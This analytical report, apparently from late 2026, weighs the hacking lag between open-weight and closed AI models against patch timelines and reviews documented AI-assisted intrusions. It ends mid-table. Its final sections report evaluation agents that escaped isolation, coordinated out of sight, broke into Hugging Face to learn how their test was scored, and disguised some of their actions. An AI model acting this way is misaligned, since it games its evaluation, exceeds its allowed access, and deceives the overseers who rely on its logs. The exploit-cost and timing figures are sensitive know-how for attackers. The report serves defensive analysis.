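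The gap might be wider on real networks than on AISI's simulated one, which is undefended, so an error-prone model can keep trying until something works. Irregular thinks the best closed models are ahead mainly because they work reliably and efficiently and recover from setbacks. These qualities should matter more when any mistake might alert someone. But a hospital network that no one monitors at night is fairly similar to the simulation.

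### Buying more attempts

An attacker can make up for an unreliable model by running it more often. Kimi K3 completed AISI's network once in ten runs, and the best closed model seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, 12 runs give it a 72% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. Still, attackers can close this kind of gap by paying for more runs, at least against a target where failed attempts go unnoticed. More runs don't help if the model cannot do the task at all. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

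AISI compared models at the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A comparison at the same cost would favour open-weight models, because one long run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as almost two with GLM-5.2 or about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GLM-5.3 has kept some of this advantage. In the Japanese tests, it used more tokens than the other two models to reach the first stage of an exploit, but this cost an estimated $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. Its attempts at all 41 flaws took 74 hours and cost $679, or about $17 each. A security researcher would charge far more for the same work, so cost is unlikely to keep an organised group from using GLM-5.3.

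### Finding flaws in the first place

Most of these tests start with a flaw that somebody has already found. The argument for the defenders' head start depends on finding flaws, and the lag there is much less certain. In June, the best models were already close to the maximum score on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym and beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Axios reported. That doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up at finding flaws, because CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to make the program crash. Epoch also suspects that leading models have essentially reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, in which case small differences between them mean little.

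Older models may already have been good at finding flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that such models could have replaced Mythos Preview. Better evidence comes from curl, which people had already searched with several AI tools. The first results that curl's maintainers received from Mythos Preview contained one real flaw, of low severity, and four false alarms.

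Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance at building exploits, but that it improved at finding flaws mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and much of its success may have come from the extra searching those credits paid for. If so, attackers willing to spend as much on an open-weight model could find many of the same flaws sooner than a lag of four to seven months suggests.

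Evidence also suggests that open-weight models still struggle with this work. Irregular gave GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 open-ended research tasks on real software. Both made some progress, but neither produced a confirmed result. GLM-5.3 did find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, but Pogorelec reports that its memory of the original code from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such memory would help an attacker much less with a company's private software. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so it isn't clear whether this inflates the scores of open or closed models more.

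### Training and copying

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company attributes all the improvement to further training, including practice on security tasks in controlled environments. In the Japanese test, the score on ExploitBench more than doubled between two models released ten weeks apart. If Z.ai's account is right, a developer that tries to close the gap at hacking can close a large part of it without paying to train a new base model.

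Training aimed at hacking may also explain why GLM-5.3 caught up unevenly. Exploits are easy to practise because a computer can immediately check whether they work. A long attack takes hours and offers fewer clear signs of progress, so a model may need much more practice to improve at it.

A developer can also save time through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios quoted researchers at Graphistry who suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the suggestion is true, releasing a closed model helps others catch up with it, and lags will tend to stay short even if frontier models improve quickly.

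Distillation may work less well for hacking, however, and The Decoder suggests this could be one reason Kimi K3 trailed so far behind at exploits. This is plausibly because closed models available to the public refuse much of this work, which leaves fewer answers to train another model on. GLM-5.3's results are harder to explain by distillation, because it nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and only selected organisations could use that closed model. This fits Z.ai's claim that the improvement came from practice, but it doesn't rule out distillation from other models.

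### Hacking compared with general ability

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more at hacking than in general ability, according to Epoch AI. It puts the hacking lag at six to seven months, while its index of general ability gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 measurement. If open-weight developers mostly copied or followed closed ones, one might expect the lag to be about the same for every ability.

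CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months, compared with only four months at hacking. CAISI's use of private tests may be part of the reason. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept secret so that developers couldn't train for it. ExploitBench is public, which is one more reason to treat GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview with some caution.

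Every measure would show a longer lag if it counted from when a laboratory first had a model instead of when it announced the model. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview that scored close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and a much stronger version by the time Glasswing began. Some testers used the early version, which is partly why people disagreed in the spring about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. An open-weight model that ties with the early version has roughly matched GPT-5.5 but still trails the later version.

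### Shrinking, steady or moving in jumps

The best evidence on the trend comes from testers who have measured the lag more than once. AISI found that it was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and four to seven months by the middle of 2026. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in July and GLM-5.3 about four months behind in September. These results suggest that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, then held roughly steady over the summer. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months comes from a different method and may count from a different date, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

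A steady lag can hide large jumps in ability on both sides. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the leading Chinese model of November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially at hacking and mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that in April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that hacking scores had followed since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

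If open-weight models had continued at their earlier pace, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between about March and June 2027. This estimate adds the usual lag of four to seven months to the seven months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. GLM-5.3 reached that level on ExploitBench in August 2026, so open-weight models made their own jump in building exploits within five months, and the lag there did not grow. They had not yet matched the April jump in long attacks when Irregular tested GLM-5.3.

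Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after all of these lag estimates. Moonshot's in-house test shows a large improvement over Kimi K3 in a little over three months. Estimating the new model's lag would require scores on the same test for closed models with known release dates, preferably measured by someone other than Moonshot.

Defenders would do better to plan for a lag of about four months than seven. The longer figures come mostly from attacks that a model has to carry out alone, but a competent criminal can take over when the model gets stuck. The shorter figures come from tasks like building an exploit, and an unpatched hospital is vulnerable as soon as a criminal has a working exploit for its software.

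## Whether fixes arrive before the attackers do

For a head start to protect a system, defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, ship it and install it before the lag runs out:

find + fix + ship + install < lag

By AISI's estimate of four to seven months, defenders have roughly 120 to 210 days from the day they get the closed model. The time taken to find a flaw includes any weeks that pass before someone uses the model on the right program.

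### How long each step takes

Finding a flaw can now be quick. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that Mozilla had found 271 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had early access to the model, so the work took longer than two weeks, but probably well under four months.

The time needed to write a fix varies much more. Mozilla could assign its own engineers, but by November open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing.

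Shipping a fix adds a few weeks even at a fast company. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026 and found a median of 19 days between Mozilla publishing the corrected code and releasing a version that contained it.

Ordinary organisations can take longer to install a fix than developers take to ship it. Each year, the telecoms company Verizon studies how organisations patch flaws that attackers are known to have used, based on a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Organisations have most reason to patch these flaws quickly, but they took a median of 43 days to patch one, up from 32 a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The median organisation also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024.

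CPO Magazine reports that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws, so the 43-day figure presumably covers only those. The data end in October 2025, so the AI developments of 2026 didn't cause the slowdown, though they have since given organisations more to patch.

If shipping a fix takes 19 days and installing it takes 43, a four-month lag leaves defenders 58 days to find and fix a flaw, and a seven-month lag leaves about 150.

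### One repair with dates

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, gives an unusually frank history of the repair in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

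One of those developers noticed the first signs of a problem in 2024. The security team suspected attackers might exploit it but found no practical way to do so. Every fix the team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

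The work became urgent on 11 August, when the security firm Calif reported that it could use this flaw to take over a server. Calif was auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the audit began |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit | 0 |
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaw | 12 |
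| 28 August | Planned release of GLM-5.3's weights | 29 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix | 83 |
| 3 December | Half of the organisations that install the fix have done so, at Verizon's median pace | 126 |

The last date is an estimate, and many organisations probably moved faster because the flaws were in the news. At Verizon's pace, the whole process takes 126 days. If open-weight models caught up four months after the audit began, the typical organisation would finish three days late. If they took seven months, it would finish almost three months early.

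Counting from the start of the audit may be too generous, because Mythos Preview had existed since April. The Foundation says it used Claude Mythos to scan PHP earlier in the year. If a model of that class could have found a working attack, the lag ended when GLM-5.3 came out, 54 days before PHP had a fix. But the Foundation says the reports from August onwards made the flaw's full impact clear, so a model like Mythos Preview may not have been able to find a working attack.

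PHP also had advantages that most open-source projects lack. The Foundation could pay several people to work on the fix full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, which it says would have been impossible without its funding. The fix still took 71 days from Calif's report.

Many servers will never receive the fix. PHP's developers issue fixes only for versions 8.2 and later. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older version, 59% of all those that reported one. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not get a patch. Some suppliers of Linux systems write their own fixes for old versions, which should help a little. A server that nobody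 patches stays vulnerable however long attackers lag behind defenders.

### Why a published fix helps weaker models

The timing condition assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves. Once a fix is public, they can compare the new code with the old to see what changed. A model that could never have found the flaw in millions of lines of code may be able to identify it from the fix. Defenders who use a frontier model to find and fix a flaw therefore also help attackers with weaker models until users install the fix.

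From the day the fix becomes visible, defenders have to meet another condition:

ship + install < time to build an exploit from the fix

When software's source code is secret, attackers can't see a fix until it ships, so only the time users take to install it matters. The lag between frontier and open-weight models affects only when open-weight models become good enough to build exploits from fixes. Once one of them can, a longer lag doesn't give users any more time to install a patch.

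Attackers used to need weeks to turn a fix into a working exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. In a 2020 study of 25 flaws by the security company Mandiant, 16 took at least a month to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the 18 Firefox fixes, and it built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, and the version of Firefox containing that fix came out 18 days after the fix became public. The researchers tested only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, so a real attack on the complete browser would have needed more work.

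Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is secret. The model built complete exploits for eight of the flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model crashed Windows using 13 of those 14. An administrator who installs fixes in the order of Microsoft's ratings may therefore leave some dangerous flaws until last.

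In these tests, Anthropic's publicly available models were much weaker. Even with its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. So in June, restricting access to Mythos Preview still kept most of this ability from attackers.

### GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

By October, anyone could download a model that could do this kind of work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model had only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt. To succeed, it had to build a web page that stole a file from a visitor's computer.

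GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

| Target | Result | Cost of each successful attack | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | all six versions compromised | about $1,000 | more than $100,000 |
| Chrome | no comparable success | – | about $100,000 |

The total for Firefox includes preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. It averages almost $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal starting from nothing would face some of these costs too, which would probably deter an amateur but not a well-funded gang. The gang's average cost per version would fall as it attacked more versions.

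Attacks on the most recent versions couldn't rely on published fixes alone and also used a flaw that nobody had made public. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw on its own in every attempt. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch expects the fix to make similar attacks harder.

The extra flaw also matters for the view that frontier models' lead protects defenders. An open-weight model found a useful zero-day in Firefox in the autumn, even though Mozilla had searched the browser with Mythos Preview in the spring. Either the stronger model missed the flaw or Mozilla introduced it later. A single search with a frontier model won't keep a program safe if its developers change the code every week.

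Neither Z.ai's own service nor the others that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch refused or blocked the work. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise but thought its activity otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. At least in this case, a criminal wouldn't have needed a private copy of the model to avoid being stopped.

The failure against Chrome is encouraging, but Ament and colleagues don't consider it strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks. They think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. They also say they make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The experiment didn't measure how much the same models help defenders, or how many criminals would go to this trouble.

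### Black October

While Epoch was running its tests, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people on social media began talking about "Black October". Lambert describes the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models "started to materialize". The known facts support only part of this interpretation.

PHP2Shell got the most attention. GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw could let strangers run code on servers that customers manage themselves, and that it affected 12 years of releases. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), by the programmer Drew Silcock, lists eight sets of problems from about a week. One involved Linux vulnerabilities that someone had accidentally posted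 in the wrong group chat.

AI's role is clearest for PHP. Calif and the cloud security company Wiz used frontier models to find the flaws and build exploits. But a person had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, so AI mainly helped show that an old worry was a real danger. The models Silcock names, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, are both closed, so the disclosure of PHP2Shell came from the defenders' head start and isn't evidence that open-weight models had caused a wave of attacks.

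Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt also came three days before the flaws' existence leaked publicly, so someone had either heard about them privately or found them independently. Attempts had reached the millions by 22 October, according to Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026).

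Most PHP2Shell attacks seem to have failed. Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, wrote on 23 October that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses making attempts in the first five days but found no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of a breach by the start of the second week, and thought defenders had "lucked out" because the flaws were so hard to exploit.

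On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. She attributes the attack to hackers with ties to China. An attacker also targeted the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, which makes a version of the Linux operating system. Arghire (2026) says in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* that hackers exploited the GitLab flaw, but The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes only an attempt.

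For PHP, fixes arrived in time for some users but not for others. Supported servers could get a fix before any reliable exploit was public, but at least one attacker was trying to exploit the flaws before anyone could install it. Defenders also had time partly because the flaws were hard to exploit, and models that are better at building exploits will reduce that protection.

The disclosures caused a lot of disruption even where no attack succeeded. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, Greig reports. According to InfoQ, server operators spent the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed.

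*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict. Between July and October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Two days after the October release, details of another serious PHP flaw became public. The project was still preparing a fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so attackers could read about the flaw for almost four weeks while users had nothing to install.

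### Faster releases

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random time during the week and goes into the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from it. Five fixes in seven then wait long enough for the attacker to finish, and the exploit works for an average of 2.5 days before the release:

5/7 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 days of exposure per fix

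With a wait of 19 days, users would be exposed for 17 days. Weekly releases could therefore cut that exposure by about nine-tenths if users install each one immediately.

Firefox's fixes don't yet reach users before attackers could exploit the flaws. Firefox already released about one version a week during the 40 days Epoch examined, and GLM-5.3 compromised all six. For each version, Epoch used fixes that were already public but not yet included. Users don't get such fixes until at least the next release, while Mozilla tests them in beta versions. Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend moving fixes from beta to release more quickly. Doing so leaves less time to catch mistakes in a fix, and an organisation that has had trouble with a hasty update may delay installing the next one.

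### Keeping fixes private

Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. If this works, attackers learn nothing during the shipping stage, and users only have to install the update before someone builds an exploit. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and also advise developers not to fix several flaws in the same update if attackers could combine the flaws.

PHP's developers tried to keep the PHP2Shell fix private until its release and nearly succeeded. They had given it in advance to companies that distribute PHP, so that those companies' users could update as soon as it became public. On 20 October, the day before the eventual release, news of the flaws spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The developers brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish the fix immediately because they were still packaging it. The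 software supplier Chainguard then published a version containing the fix about six hours before the official release. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

CrowdSec blocked a request aimed at one of the flaws at 10:37 that morning, more than three hours before PHP released the fix. The more widely used a program is, the more companies need to know about a flaw in it, and the harder the flaw is to keep secret.

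Even if a software company keeps a flaw secret while fixing it, attackers can find the flaw by studying the fix once it is released. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but Mythos Preview could still build exploits by examining the updated programs. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do this, though it expects the threat to grow as they improve.

### Automatic updates

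Automatic updates shorten the last stage without relying on users to remember. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. Companies usually spread an update through their networks in stages, so that a faulty one breaks only a few computers. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages this process, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the devices received the patch.

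A hospital could install every update on the day it is released, but a bad update could then stop its systems while patients need them. Testing updates first used to carry little risk because attackers needed weeks to build an exploit. Now each day of testing may leave the hospital open to attack.

Emergency deadlines can also be too slow. In September, attackers began exploiting a critical GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). That month, CISA gave US government agencies three days to patch a GitLab flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). Three days is much shorter than Verizon's 43-day median, but a deadline that short would still have come two days after the first attacks on the flaw Arghire describes.

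Installing an update doesn't always remove the flaw, either. Alpine Linux's administrators found that their server was still vulnerable after the GitLab upgrade, because the flaw was in Ruby, the separate programming language that GitLab runs on. They rebuilt the server. An organisation that treats such an upgrade as a complete fix may wrongly think it is protected.

### Equipment that rarely or never gets updates

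Many devices can't be updated weekly. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household equipment. Some of these can be updated only during planned maintenance, some depend on the manufacturer for new software, and some must run without interruption. KIberblick reports that Epoch is especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

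PHP also runs on a lot of old equipment, including 12-year-old home routers and network storage devices. Sanabria considers these low risk as long as people on untrusted networks can't reach them, and advises organisations to patch their public websites first. If a device will never get a fix, its owner can still protect it by disconnecting it from the internet or restricting who can reach it.

Filters can also block an attack before it reaches a vulnerable machine. CrowdSec, which sells this service, had a filter for PHP2Shell almost four hours before the official fix, and its customers could use it without changing PHP. But a filter only protects machines whose traffic passes through it, so an attacker who has logged in to a hospital's network with a stolen password may be able to reach an old medical device directly.

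Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to write software with fewer flaws. Developers can rewrite important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and add protections that block whole groups of exploits. This would leave fewer fixes to install, but it will do little for routers and scanners already in use that their manufacturers have stopped updating.

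## What documented intrusions show

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly documented a successful intrusion that a private copy of an open-weight model carried out by itself. The clearest cases involve closed models, and OpenAI caused the most capable autonomous attack by accident. Attackers may have preferred closed models because they were better at hacking. But companies that run closed models can see misuse and publish what they find, while outsiders can't see what happens on a criminal's own machine.

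### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity among its users. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 targets worldwide, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). When Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November, it said the group had breached a few of the targets and that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

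*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, describes how the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude. Claude ran commands itself, used the results to decide what to do next, and linked scouting, breaking in, spreading and stealing data into a single operation. The victims included governments and critical infrastructure in several countries.

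Anthropic had the logs, so there is little doubt that the model was Claude. But outsiders can't check the figure of 80% to 90%, which measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. People may still have made the most important decisions, such as which organisations to attack.

The campaign took place before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and GLM-5.2 later got about as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. So from June 2026, a similar group could probably have run a similar campaign on its own hardware, where Anthropic would not have seen it.

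### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users, 560, used Claude to help develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to spread from one machine to another inside a network.

Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

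That may be right, but the score doesn't measure whether any attack succeeded, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also chose accounts it knew enough about rather than a random sample, which probably over-represents people who did a lot of their work through Claude.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). GTG-1002 scored 100 but used 30 recognised hacking techniques, a number that dozens of medium-risk users matched or exceeded. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Attackers can build such software around an open-weight model too.

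Most of the misuse in the study was preparation, such as writing malware and making it harder to detect. This work is closer to AISI's short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, than to a long attack on a network. Many of these users could probably have switched to an open-weight model by the summer of 2026 and lost little. If they did, the only sign Anthropic would have seen is a drop in the number of accounts to ban.

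### Google's threat reports

Google publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI, based on misuse of its closed model Gemini and break-ins its staff investigate. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026) described groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using AI for research, coding and tailored scam emails. Google had not yet seen any of them gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

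Three months later, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit Google had found that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the maker of the affected software, a popular administration tool, and thinks it may have stopped the attack. The exploit got around the tool's second login check but worked only for someone who already had a valid password.

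Google inferred that AI was used from the style of the code, which was full of textbook-like explanations and included a made-up severity score. It is highly confident that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, but it doesn't know which one, though it believes it wasn't Gemini. The case is good evidence that criminals were using AI to help with zero-days by May, before GLM-5.2 came out, but it doesn't show whether they used an open-weight or a closed model.

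Google also found attackers putting considerable effort into keeping their access to closed models. Some pooled many accounts or created them automatically, which hid their activity from the developers and made banned accounts easy to replace. A criminal toolkit called Xanthorox ran on commercial products, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI. Google concluded that attackers struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones.

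These findings count against the idea that criminals switch to private models as soon as they can. They also show why a seller's claim to run a private model isn't good evidence that one exists. But the findings predate GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. At that time, an attacker who gave up closed models had to accept a weaker substitute.

### Cases attributed to open-weight models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) warned that attackers were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. An early example was PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian targets. The malware prompted Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. The hackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could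 have cut off their access.

In the best-documented case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai who used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous attacker. In a session on 7 May 2026, the hacker set the initial task, and the model looked for promising flaws, downloaded exploits that others had published and searched for vulnerable machines. When its first choice didn't work, it compared ten families of products and moved on to another target.

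DeepSeek probed about 40 addresses without breaking into any. It found three machines running vulnerable software, but their login settings blocked the attack. The hacker had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. He tried to exploit more than 460 targets in all.

Unit 42 thinks the autonomous attacks narrowly failed and would have worked against targets with weaker settings. It also estimates that DeepSeek took minutes to do analysis that would take a person hundreds of hours. That estimate seems high for a search that reached about 40 addresses. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Still, its description of the failures is detailed, and DeepSeek did change its plan without help.

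A closed model may also have helped with the attacks that worked. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, access to the folders where he developed exploits, but Unit 42 found no record of what he asked it to do. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. DeepSeek's weights were free to download, but the hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service, so the case is better evidence of DeepSeek's weak safeguards than of the risks of a private copy.

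The flaws DeepSeek tried to exploit were already public, and at least some had fixes. A frontier model that could find new flaws would have done little to protect these targets. Their owners needed to install updates and use sensible login settings.

Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 thinks these groups favour DeepSeek, an open-weight model, because it performs well and they can customise it. But the company couldn't always identify which model the groups used, and they may have had other reasons to attack more often. TeamT5's claim is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a case in which investigators have the attacker's files.

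The most serious possible case is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports, based on findings from the Israeli security company Dream, that up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but reported no disruption.

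Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. The attackers' tool combined two open-source agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model take actions. Such frameworks work just as well with a closed model like Claude as with an open-weight model like DeepSeek, so their use doesn't show which kind of model was involved. The attack shows what AI agents could do to a government in July, but it isn't evidence for or against the ability of open-weight models to do the same.

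Dream called this the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as near-autonomous, since GTG-1002 had already compromised government targets in an operation that Claude mostly carried out. Large-scale hacking doesn't require an AI agent. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group whose human-built scanning system operated from 2018 until June 2026 and had NASA and the US Senate among its targets.

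### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used weaker safeguards than those on its public products to see what the models were capable of. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face over several days.

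OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack on Hugging Face to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained some private data and many login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

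OpenAI let outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

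No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had been assigned a flaw that couldn't be exploited. They looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI later found that the attack had gained them nothing, because the scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

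This is one of the best-documented cases because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 full transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions, so even a developer's logs may not be entirely accurate.

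### How well each case identifies the model

| Case | Model | What the model did | Who says so | Evidence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | 80% to 90% of the work | Anthropic | strong: developer's logs |
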